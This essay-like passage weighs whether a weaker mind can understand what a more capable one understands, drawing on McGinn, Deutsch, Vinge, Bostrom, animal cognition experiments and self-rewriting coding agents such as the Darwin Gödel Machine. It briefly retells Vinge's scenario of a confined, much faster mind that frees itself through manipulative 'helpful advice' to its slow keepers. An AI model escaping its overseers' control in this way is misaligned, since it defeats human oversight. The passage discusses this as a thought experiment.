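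Demircioglu claims only that the comparison makes it worth taking seriously that some truths are closed to us, without showing that this is so. He likens it to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways, such as having moons. Even Kriegel grants the possibility in general terms, writing that we can't presume an evolved mind is immune to all "principled ignorance". In a second paper, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), Demircioglu argues that Kriegel's direct case against McGinn is also unconvincing.

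Thomas Nagel had already described creatures who can ask questions but can't understand some of the answers. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines a species whose members all have a permanent mental age of nine. They have a language and know a good deal about the world, but they can't understand general relativity. If one of them suggested that reality might contain things none of them could ever conceive, he would be right, although he couldn't give an example. Nagel thinks we are probably in the same position. He holds that what exists doesn't depend on what we can think.

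Nagel's example of a species whose minds never mature past age nine answers Dennett's complaint that closed minds can't ask questions, but it assumes that such minds could never grasp some truths, which Deutsch would dispute. Real nine-year-olds grow up, so nobody knows what a nine-year-old's mind could learn in a thousand years if it never matured. If it could learn general relativity, Nagel's species is slow rather than closed. His example makes it easy to imagine creatures that talk and reason yet are closed to some truths, but it doesn't show that such creatures are possible.

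### Having the right theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn fails to distinguish two kinds of closure. Representational closure means that people could never produce the true theory of something, while psychological closure means that they could produce it but never grasp it intuitively. They think McGinn's evidence concerns only our bafflement, and that bafflement doesn't stop scientists from finding true theories. Quantum mechanics predicts experimental results extremely accurately, though the physicist Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". People can also clearly grasp a false theory, as astronomers did for centuries with the theory that the sun goes round the Earth.

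This criticism is partly fair. When McGinn argues that nothing we could see in a brain would explain consciousness, his evidence is that we would still feel baffled. But his argument about inference is meant to show that we could never arrive at the concept of P, which would be representational closure. He also thinks the mystery would disappear if God gave us P "on a plate", so he isn't describing people who have the right theory and merely find it strange.

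Boudry, Vlerick and Edis use the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, as a clearer example of the distinction. Nobody can picture one the way we picture a cube, but its properties are easy to work out. If you slide a square out of its own plane, you get a cube. The square's 4 edges appear twice, at the start and the end of the slide, and each of its 4 corners traces out a new edge, which makes 12. If you slide a cube in a fourth direction, its 12 edges appear twice and its 8 corners trace out 8 more, so a tesseract has 32.

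Someone who has followed this can explain why the number is 32. She can also work out that the five-dimensional version has 80 edges, and object if a book gives 79. By this report's definition she understands it, even if she can't picture it or finds it bizarre. Someone who can only put numbers into a formula has a true theory, and Vlerick and Boudry might say that she has representational access to its subject, but she can't explain why the theory is true. They regard psychological closure as irrelevant to the progress of science, and perhaps it is. But psychological closure would matter a great deal to the comparison of minds if a weaker mind could use a stronger one's theories but never explain why they are true.

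Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument for closure fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

### Tools, writing and other people

According to Boudry and colleagues, the mysterians are also wrong to consider only a single unaided brain. We can't see X-rays, but we can record them on film. No scientist could calculate the climate's behaviour in her head, so scientists use mathematical models and computers. They also rely on one another. Probably no single person understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but the scientific community collectively does.

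Metaphors also help, and people can build one on another. The solar system was once hard to understand, and Isaac Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. The physicist Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system. Physicists have since replaced Rutherford's picture, but students still use it as a step towards better ones. Boudry and colleagues say that an expert in quantum mechanics can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before doing the full calculation, while a beginner can only trust the mathematics. Noticing errors is one test of understanding, so Feynman's remark may be too pessimistic.

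McGinn could answer that a tool is useful only if it delivers something a human mind can grasp. A Geiger counter helps us detect radiation because it turns radiation into clicks, which we can already hear. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, he lists "Intelligibility is a matter of cognitive endowment" among the tenets of his view, and new instruments don't change that endowment. If the Humean mind were given a textbook on molecules, it could copy out the book and perhaps use the formulas, but if it really can't form the idea of a molecule, it still wouldn't know why the pressure rises. The same answer applies to teamwork. If a thousand people each understood one part of a theory but nobody understood how the parts fit together, no human mind would have grasped the theory.

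This is a good reply if some concepts are closed to us, but it doesn't show that any are. Writing and mathematics have given people new concepts, including the curved space-time in the aliens' report, and nobody can predict what later tools will add. Boudry and colleagues conclude that mysterians should have to show that no possible combination of tools could help. Like Deutsch's demand for an explanation, this is fair to McGinn, who claims that human intelligence will "never unravel" consciousness, but not to Rees, since nobody could survey every tool that people might invent.

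They also expect that a limit would feel more like a swamp than a wall. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but progress would never have to stop. This is a practical limit, like the truth table with 60 components. It might keep us from understanding a great deal, but more time and help would still make a difference.

### Whether language and mathematics have the same limits

All these tools depend on human language, or on mathematics that people have written down. In an essay on what we can know about things we can't even imagine, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) calls language perhaps our most important "cognitive prosthesis", but also "horribly limited". Mathematics may be deeply limited as well, because people ultimately formulate it in language, as finite strings of symbols. If so, the tools that Boudry and colleagues rely on could share a limit that we would never notice,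 because we would be looking for it with the same tools.

Wolpert's examples of the ant and the paramecium, a single-celled creature that lives in ponds, suggest another answer to Dennett. A paramecium has no notion of a question. Asking questions is so basic to how we find things out that we can hardly imagine inquiry without it, but we could lack something equally basic. In that case, our ability to ask questions would be a real advance on the paramecium but still wouldn't be enough to understand every truth.

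Finite strings have provable limits. You can put all the finite strings of symbols in a language into a numbered list, starting with the shortest. Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can contain all the real numbers, which include those whose decimals go on forever without a pattern. Most real numbers therefore have no description in that language. But a more capable mind that also used finite strings would have the same limit. Wolpert's suggestion would distinguish that mind from ours only if it could use something that no finite string can capture. If that mind is an ordinary computer, however powerful, its program is itself a finite string.

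This makes the use of finite strings a weak reason to think that another mind could understand what ours can't. It doesn't rule out closure, because we might be able to write down another mind's program and still not understand its ideas. Wolpert calls his own answer "partial, sort-of, sideways".

### What would count as evidence

Nobody can explain a truth that is closed to the human mind, because explaining it would show that it wasn't closed. But we can sometimes know that something exists without being able to give an example. Cantor's argument shows that some numbers have no description in a given language, without describing any of them.

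To prove closure in the same way, someone would need an exact account of how people form concepts, and would then have to show that a true theory required a concept this process could never produce. McGinn attempts this, but his account of concept formation is too rough. Boudry and colleagues add that he would also need to know the nature of consciousness, which he says we can't know. This goes a little too far, because a person can know what a theory has to explain without having the theory, as the Humean mind does when it wonders about the gas. But McGinn would need to know enough about the missing explanation to show that none of our concepts could supply it.

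Evidence could also come from a more capable mind, if we met one. Suppose it used a theory of consciousness to make surprising predictions, which we tested and found correct. We would then have good reason to think the theory was true, even if we didn't understand it. Suppose also that it spent many years trying to teach us the theory. If people learned to use its equations but could never explain them, apply them to a new kind of case or notice a mistake in them, that would be some evidence of closure.

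The way we failed to understand a more capable teacher would also help show why we failed. If we lacked only working memory, we should find short explanations easier than long ones, and we should do better when the teacher used smaller steps and let us take notes. If we couldn't form a necessary concept, even a short explanation would defeat us, and smaller steps wouldn't help. Slow but steady improvement would suggest that the subject was hard for us but not closed to us.

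Failing to understand the theory could never prove that it was closed to us, since a better teacher or a new notation might help us understand it. But McGinn's definition applies to a whole type of mind, so if even one ordinary person understood the theory, it would not be closed to the rest of us.

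## The view that a more capable mind differs in kind

McGinn asked whether a mind like ours could reach a particular truth. Vernor Vinge asked instead how a mind far better than ours would differ from a human who simply thought very fast. He expected computers to produce such minds within a few decades.

### Vinge's fast dog

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge asks whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He imagines you locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you, so that each second for them gives you more than eleven days to think. He has little doubt that within a few years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Vinge calls a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster, weakly superhuman. Bostrom later called it a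 speed superintelligence.

Vinge holds that strong superhumanity would be more than a human-level mind running faster. He admits that he can't say precisely what it would be like, so he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expects the answer to be no, although he adds that a cleverly rewired dog might do better.

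Deutsch and Egan could agree with him about the dog, because their claims cover only minds that can already form explanations. The example shows that some minds would gain no understanding from extra speed, but it doesn't show that a human facing a more capable mind would be in the dog's position.

A thousand years without an insight is also weaker evidence than it sounds. People with brains much like ours lived for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone farmed. An observer who watched one band of them for a thousand of those years might have seen no new ideas. But a baby from that band, brought up today, could presumably learn physics. Dogs have lived with people for more than ten thousand years, and nobody has taught one why the moon has phases. Teaching is a better test than waiting because the pupil only has to understand ideas that the teacher supplies.

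Vinge suggests that strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem they were working on. Such minds would be very strange to us. But he doesn't name anything that one of them would understand and a sped-up human never could, and it is hard to see how anyone could name it.

### Quality superintelligence

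Bostrom calls the stronger kind of mind a quality superintelligence, which he defines as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper about deliberately limiting machines, quotes this definition and points out that restricting a machine's hardware might hold it to human speed but still leave it qualitatively superintelligent.

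The definition doesn't explain what "qualitatively smarter" means. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, a qualitatively smarter mind could do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it were no better or faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive ability with people who lack it.

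Comparing people is more useful here, because both can explain things. Someone who can't recognise faces can often still identify a friend by her voice, her hair or the way she walks. It takes longer and sometimes fails, but general reasoning makes up for much of the missing ability. If every gap between us and a more capable mind were like this, Egan would be right, and "can't in practice" would mean only that we were too slow. Bostrom's wording allows for that, but Vinge seems to be making a stronger claim.

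Machines could also far outperform people without being better in this sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. The advantages it lists include reading several books in seconds, thinking faster on better hardware and sharing what one copy has learned with all the others. A threshold theorist such as Deutsch could accept all of these, since they are advantages of speed and cooperation.

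The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim in *Complex Novelty* (2008), an essay about whether someone who lived a very long time would run out of interesting things to learn. He says that a mind can't have some insights at all unless its brain is big enough and well enough designed. He doesn't think humans are at the maximum, or that there should be a maximum. He notes that Egan seems to believe the reverse.

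Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube, from which people can learn general ideas such as parity, which means whether a number is odd or even. A quarter turn of one face moves four corner pieces in a ring, which has the same effect as three swaps of two pieces, and it does the same to four edge pieces. Every quarter turn therefore amounts to six swaps, so any series of turns amounts to an even number of swaps. If somebody takes a cube apart and puts it back together with just two pieces exchanged, no series of turns will solve it, because that would take an odd number of swaps. A person who understands parity can stop trying to solve such a cube, knowing that it is impossible. Yudkowsky would bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone to understand parity.

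He would probably win. But the chimpanzee example has the same weakness as Vinge's dog example, since a chimpanzee may not be able to explain anything. The essay says that the claim about larger and better brains is too deep to explore there, so it doesn't argue that someone who understands parity could still be unable to understand something else.

Yudkowsky gives an argument that there will always be more to learn. The Busy Beaver number for a given number of states is the most steps that any Turing machine with that many states can run, starting on a blank tape, before it stops. For one to four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five, Yudkowsky gave 47,176,870 as the believed answer, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can compute all of these numbers, so Yudkowsky cautiously suggests that the sequence contains an endless series of insights that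 don't reduce to earlier ones. But Deutsch also expects discovery to go on forever, so even if Yudkowsky is right, we can't infer from this whether some minds are shut out of some of those insights.

### One threshold or a ladder

Deutsch, Egan and Aaronson believe there is a single threshold, which humans have crossed. Minds above it can all eventually understand the same things, although some are much faster or know much more. Yudkowsky believes there are endlessly many thresholds above us, and that a mind below any one of them can never understand certain things that a mind above it can. A finite number of such thresholds above us would also contradict the universality thesis.

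One argument for the ladder is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the highest possible kind of understanding began at the level of intelligence where farming became possible. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and human brains have probably changed little since. Our ancestors became more intelligent over millions of years until they could build a civilisation, and they built one before evolution had made them much more intelligent. We are therefore probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could have done it.

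This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that intelligence rises smoothly and just happens to stop with us. It has less force against Deutsch, who thinks that the ability to explain made civilisation possible. If so, the first species to acquire it would soon build a civilisation and find no higher kind of mind, and there would be no coincidence to account for. The simplicity argument can't settle whether explanation made a jump like the one in number systems, because that is the point in dispute.

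Others deny that the gap between dogs and us is evidence that a future mind could be as far beyond us. They argue that comprehension began with language, so no animal stands to dogs as dogs stand to us. A fish, for example, doesn't find dogs incomprehensible, because it doesn't try to comprehend anything. On this view the history of minds contains only one such break, which is too few to extrapolate from.

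Supporters of the ladder can fairly answer that one break proves that breaks can happen, but this makes a second break possible, not likely. Vinge does offer an earlier step, from natural selection, which tries out solutions on living animals, to people, who try them out in their heads thousands of times faster. But natural selection isn't a mind, and the advantage he describes is speed.

The claim that comprehension began with language is partly testable. If it is true, animals should show little of the reasoning that goes into understanding. If instead monkeys could do some of it, apes more and humans more still, and each could learn something that those below never could, there would be distinct levels of understanding below ours and better reason to expect some above it. A third possibility is that animals have the same abilities as we do, but to a lesser degree. That would make our own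 level look less special, but it would also suggest that a more capable mind would differ from ours only in degree.

### Relations between relations

Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, "is certainly one of degree and not of kind" (quoted in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*). Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. They reviewed existing experiments on animals' reasoning about objects, causes, space and other minds, and looked for a common pattern in what the animals failed to do.

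One proposed difference in kind is in reasoning about relations. Many animals can learn to respond to a relation they can see, such as which of two boxes is larger. It is harder to compare relations. In one task, the experimenter shows an animal a picture of two identical apples, then offers it a choice between a picture of two identical cups and a picture of a shoe and a ball. None of the new objects looks like an apple. The right choice is the cups, because they match each other, as the apples do. If the first picture shows an apple and a hat, the right choice is the shoe and the ball.

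Some animals have passed tests of this kind, but Penn and colleagues think the animals may have used a simpler cue. Two different pictures contain more variety than two identical ones, so an animal could match the amount of variety without any idea of sameness as a relation. Their reasoning is in the spirit of the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it.

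*Darwin's mistake* argues that animals lack most of the abilities of a physical symbol system, which is a system, such as a computer program, that combines symbols by rules and keeps track of the role each one plays. For example, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same symbols in different roles. According to the paper, this gap between human and animal minds appears in nearly every area of thought and runs deeper than language or culture alone can explain.

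An old experiment shows what the gap might look like. *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure* describes how the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana from the ceiling and left boxes lying about. Sultan, the cleverest of his chimpanzees, picked up a second box and put it beside the first, then held it in the air diagonally above, instead of simply stacking it on top. Köhler concluded that chimpanzees have practically no grasp of statics, the study of why things stay up. Sultan knew that a box could help him but seems not to have known why one box will hold up another.

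Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, describes the response of scientists who commented on *Darwin's mistake* as mainly "vigorous opposition" and says several of them cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Others accepted the gap between human and animal minds but disagreed about its cause. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that people are extraordinarily good with relations, but they give equal importance to language and other symbols. In their account, a child with some inborn talent for comparing things learns words such as "same" and "bigger", the words make further comparisons easier, and those comparisons help the child learn more words. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds the evidence about animals convincing and asks whether the gap is a product of symbols outside the head.

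Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2008) attribute the difference to the ability to link mental representations temporarily and relink them in new ways, which they think depends on working memory. If they are right, what looks like a difference in kind might come from a difference in capacity. The most damaging criticism comes from Bermúdez (2008), who says in *The reinterpretation hypothesis* that Penn and colleagues only redescribe the gap without explaining it. An account that names what animals can't do but gives no mechanism doesn't let us work out what a better mind could do that we can't.

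If Penn and colleagues are right, minds can differ in kind. But the only break they find is between humans and other animals, which is what we would expect if there were a single threshold that only humans had crossed. Their paper also challenges the claim that comprehension began with language, since they think something deeper than language separates us from other animals.

Gentner and Christie's account fits a difference in degree better than a difference in kind. A modest inborn advantage could become enormous once each new word made the next idea easier to learn. Comparing a chimpanzee with an educated adult would then exaggerate the difference between their brains. Vinding (2020) similarly argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in that we can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate well within our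 groups.

Yudkowsky raises the same issue in *New report*, a summary of his longer paper on how quickly machine intelligence might grow. He asks how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from each human being smarter than each chimpanzee, and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge. A machine might be smarter than we are by as much as we are smarter than chimpanzees, but it couldn't repeat the one-time gain, because people can already accumulate knowledge. If most of the gap came from that gain, the gap is a poor guide to the next step up the ladder, from humans to machines.

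### Chimpanzees that remember numerals

If humans understood more than chimpanzees only because we can hold more in mind, we should beat them at tests of memory. But Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) that young chimpanzees did better than human adults at remembering numerals. They tested six chimpanzees, in three mother-offspring pairs, and gave people the same task on the same apparatus.

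In the best-known version, five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at scattered places on a touch screen. White squares then covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that when the numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second, students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu both got the order right about 80 percent of the time. When the numerals stayed visible for only 210 milliseconds, the students' accuracy fell to about 40 percent, while Ayumu's remained near 80.

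Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, though, and the students hadn't practised. Other psychologists later repeated the test and let people practise first, and two university students did substantially better than Ayumu. Vinding's statement that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans is therefore too strong.

The experiment still counts against one simple explanation of the gap, that a chimpanzee only needs more of this kind of memory. Ayumu could take in and keep five numerals at least as well as a student who was new to the game, and no chimpanzee can do a student's coursework. But the task mostly requires a player to keep a picture in mind for a moment. It doesn't require combining the items in new ways, which is the use of working memory that Halford and colleagues think matters. The result therefore doesn't favour either the threshold or the ladder.

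### Brackets, calls and changes of mind

Later experiments tested abilities that many people had thought only humans had, such as nesting, in which one complete pattern sits inside another, as a clause can sit inside a sentence. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (2020), Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues taught subjects to touch brackets on a screen in orders such as { } and { [ ] }. They then showed the subjects round and square brackets together, a combination none of them had practised. A subject who had learned to put one pair inside the other would touch ( [ ] ), while one who had not might touch ( [ ) ].

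Adults from the United States, adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia and children aged three to five all produced nested orders without further help. Monkeys did so only after additional training. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Diana Liao and colleagues gave a similar test to two crows. The crows did about as well as the children and better than the monkeys, and they continued to produce nested orders when the sequences grew longer.

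Critics have argued that the crows could have done this by learning which bracket tends to follow which, without grasping the pattern. Short sequences are also limited evidence, because even one of Aaronson's finite automata could handle brackets nested two or three deep. People are not good at deep nesting either. Most readers have to work at "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", which has only two clauses inside the main one, though with a pencil they can handle twenty. The human advantage may lie less in nesting than in writing things down and using what we have written, which is roughly Egan's view.

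These results favour the view that minds differ in degree rather than in kind. Nesting doesn't seem to separate humans cleanly from other animals, and more teaching could fix the monkeys' failure. The species also don't fall into ordered levels, since a crow outperformed an animal much more closely related to us.

Language may also have a longer history. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend, in *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo vocal system* (2025), analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos. They noted the context of each recording using a list of more than 300 features, and estimated what each call meant from the situations in which the animals made it. They found four combinations of calls whose meanings depended on the meanings of their parts. In three of these, one call seemed to change the meaning of the other, as "good" does in "good cook", where it describes the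 person's cooking and not her character.

This weakens the claim that comprehension arrived all at once with language, because one of the main components of language seems to be older than humans. But a few two-call combinations are very far from a system that can express any number of new thoughts. Someone who believes in a threshold could compare bonobo calls to the early numerals that ran out of symbols, and say that both came before the jump.

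*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, is the study that bears most directly on understanding. A chimpanzee had to find food in one of two boxes. It first got evidence for one box and made a choice, then got evidence for the other and could change its mind. Some evidence was strong, such as a view of the food, and some was weak, such as a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger than the old and to stay when it was weaker. They also took account of evidence about their evidence, giving a rattle less weight once they had learned that a stone could have made it.

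Noticing errors is one test of understanding, and these chimpanzees seem to have noticed that they had been wrong and why. That favours Darwin over Penn and colleagues, at least for simple beliefs about where food is. Researchers already disagreed about what chimpanzees know about knowledge. *Crossing the Rubicon*, a review of research on language and evolution, contrasts *Darwin's mistake* with another conclusion from the same period, that chimpanzees understand what others know and intend but not what they believe. Vinge's dog may also be less limited than he assumed. *Popperian Dogs*, a review of reasoning in dogs, cites growing evidence that animals make sophisticated decisions, and adds that human reasoning has proved less than perfectly rational.

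The animal evidence as a whole makes a single sharp break between human and animal minds less likely than it looked in 2008. It doesn't establish differences in kind among animals, because none of these studies shows one kind of animal grasping something that another could never learn. It also doesn't refute Deutsch, who could say that animals have many of the parts of a mind that can explain things but haven't put them together.

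### Minds that don't fit on one scale

The ladder and the slope both require that minds can be ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such ranking is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them.

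Suppose one mind scores 9 out of 10 for geometry and 2 for conversation, while another scores 5 for both. If the two subjects count equally, the first mind has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. If conversation counts double, the second does, 5 to about 4.3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that for any formula for overall intelligence, someone could propose another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

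Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics treat such mistakes as proof that the machine understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are unintelligent. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers tricked by altered pictures were responding consistently to real features that human eyes can't see. People discovered those features by experiment, so in this case a strange way of sorting the world was still accessible to us.

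Even without a single scale of capability, one mind is clearly more capable than another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, because it then comes out ahead however the subjects are weighted. Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, which requires a mind to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest, comes close to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a mind is much less likely than one that far surpasses us in some things and falls short in others.

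We can use the same idea to state the dispute about understanding more clearly, by listing everything each mind could ever understand with unlimited time and notebooks. According to the universality thesis, all minds that can explain things have the same list. If minds form a ladder, each higher mind's list contains everything on the lists below it and more. Two lists could also overlap only partly, so that each mind could understand some things the other never could.

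Chilson and Schwitzgebel are writing about what minds can achieve, and they don't claim that lists of this kind overlap. A mind that is bad at a task today might understand it after a thousand years. Deutsch could therefore accept nearly everything they say, since two minds with the same list could work through it at different speeds and in a different order. Their argument is harder to reconcile with Vinge and Yudkowsky, who both write as if minds came in levels. If minds are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, a machine could be beyond us in mathematics and still have something to learn from us about conversation. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mind is stronger in a particular subject than which is stronger overall.

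## The view that a weaker mind can catch up by changing itself

McGinn's closure and Yudkowsky's thresholds both limit a mind of a given kind, so a mind that could change its own kind might get past them. This makes self-modification the most promising way for a weaker mind to catch up. Defenders of this view can accept that our present brains could never grasp some truths, even with a notebook and unlimited time.

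They start from the fact that a more capable mind is a physical thing whose parts are arranged in a certain way. If it understands something that we can't, the arrangement must be the reason. A weaker mind that gradually rearranged itself until it was as well organised would understand as much. Many small evolutionary changes to brains led from animals that couldn't explain anything to people who can, so at least one such path exists.

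### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom makes a similar argument about speed, quality and collective superintelligence, the last of which consists of many smaller minds working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, each kind is especially good at different tasks, which make up what Bostrom calls its direct reach. A million ordinary engineers could design the parts of an aircraft at the same time, for example, but they might be little better than one engineer at a proof in which every step depends on the one before. A very fast mind would suit the proof. But each kind could in time build the others, so all three could eventually get the same tasks done, and Bostrom therefore says they have the same indirect reach. He says present-day humans have it too, if we can eventually build some kind of superintelligence.

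But a mind can get a task done without understanding it. Two parents who never learned calculus may raise a daughter who becomes a physicist. They can then get calculus problems solved through her, but they still don't understand calculus. Building a better mind lets the builder catch up only if the builder can learn from that mind, merge with it or become it. If learning from it were enough, Egan would already be right about us and nobody would need to change, so the argument for catching up depends on the weaker mind changing itself.

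The change to the mind could be small. If Striepe is right that some relationships have to be held in mind all at once, a person who can hold four items and needs to hold seven will fail no matter how much she writes down. She might succeed with a larger working memory, which Deutsch thinks technology could provide.

Vinge's dog would need a much larger change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the talk that introduced the sped-up dog, Vinge adds that we might see something different if the dog's mind were first "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed. This is a reasonable guess, because speed only lets a mind do more of the thinking it can already do. But like the ape in Deutsch's thought experiment, the dog would need people to make the change.

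### Whether a mind could find its own improvements

An agent that wants to improve itself has to design the improvement, or at least recognise one. If that takes the abilities it lacks, it cannot improve itself.

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program for which this problem can be stated exactly. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about its surroundings, and what counts as success. One part of the program works on its assigned task, while another searches for new code and a proof that running that code now would bring more success than leaving the program alone. When the machine finds both, it runs the new code, which may replace even the part that searches for proofs.

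Suppose a Gödel machine has 1,000 hours left to run and earns one point an hour. A rewrite that takes 10 hours and then raises the rate to 1.1 points an hour would increase its total from 1,000 points to 1,089. Before accepting the rewrite, the machine must also prove that switching now beats waiting, because it might find a better rewrite an hour later if it keeps its current program. Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite the machine accepts is therefore the best available, given its axioms and resources.

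A Gödel machine is limited by what it can prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the kind it uses, if it includes ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited time and memory must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. A second machine with stronger axioms might prove the same improvement useful and adopt it. This is one of the few clear cases in which a weaker agent's limit has nothing to do with speed or memory.

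Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists that a rewrite would help, "then humans cannot do much either." This seems wrong, since people often adopt improvements without first proving that they will help. A cook who wonders whether a sharper knife would help can buy one and try it. The Gödel machine gets stuck because it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would help, so the objection is weaker against an agent that experiments.

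### Programs that rewrite themselves by trial

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with experiment. They started with a coding agent, which is a language model plus ordinary code that gives it instructions and tools. At first it had only two tools, for running commands and for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent studied records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it worked and could still edit code.

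After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in software projects, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other things, the agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to try a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

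When the original agent did all the rewriting, scores rose early but soon levelled off, so having improved agents make the later changes helped. A second comparison showed that the archive helped too. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored worse than its parent, but its descendants beat every earlier agent. A program that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those versions. An agent therefore doesn't have to recognise every useful change when it makes it, as long as it keeps the versions that score worse and can return to them.

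The agent acquired better tools and working habits, but its language model never changed. Other models could use these improvements. When the researchers put a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent's code, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent in the original code. Zhang and colleagues say their system could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left that for later work because training is expensive.

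Several successors changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify based on each agent's own score and how well its descendants have done (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026). According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), it reached 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. But it used a different language model, so we can't tell from this score how much the new search method helped.

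Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, made it easier for an agent to find its own faults. Earlier agents usually studied one failed attempt at a time. Suppose a task requires abilities A, B, C and D, and the agent fails because one of them is faulty. If it picks one at random to repair, it has a one in four chance of being right. If it also fails a task that requires C, D, E and F, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in C or D, so its chance rises to one in two. Their system lets an agent make comparisons like this, or compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task, which gives it better evidence about itself without making it any cleverer.

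Liu and colleagues used a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and changed only the code around it. Its Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent, higher than that of GPT-5, which they estimate is about 117 times larger. The comparison isn't quite a fair test of whether a weaker mind can overtake a stronger one by modifying itself, because GPT-5's score comes from a public leaderboard, where it ran without the evolved code. When the researchers gave that code to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9 percent.

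### Improving the ability to improve

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent followed a fixed procedure, written by people, to look for its next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too. The table compares their system with two of the others.

| System | What it could rewrite | What stayed fixed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
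| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and ways of working | Language model, tests, procedure for proposing changes, rules for choosing parents | SWE-bench, 20 to 50%; Polyglot, 14.2 to 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for proposing changes | Language model, tests, rules for choosing parents | Polyglot, 8.4 to 26.7%; predicting whether reviewers accept a paper, 0 to 71% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and ways of working | Language model, tests, search rules | Polyglot, 50.8 to 93.3% |

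The first agent scored 0 percent because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 71 percent came just from learning the right format.

A later experiment gives better evidence on whether self-modification extends what an agent can reach or only gets it there faster. Hyperagents that had practised on paper reviews and robotics were given an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and their improvement procedure was kept fixed for 50 rounds. The typical run ended with a score of 0 using the original procedure and 0.63 using the one the hyperagents had developed on other subjects. They had learned something general about how to improve, including keeping notes on which changes had worked.

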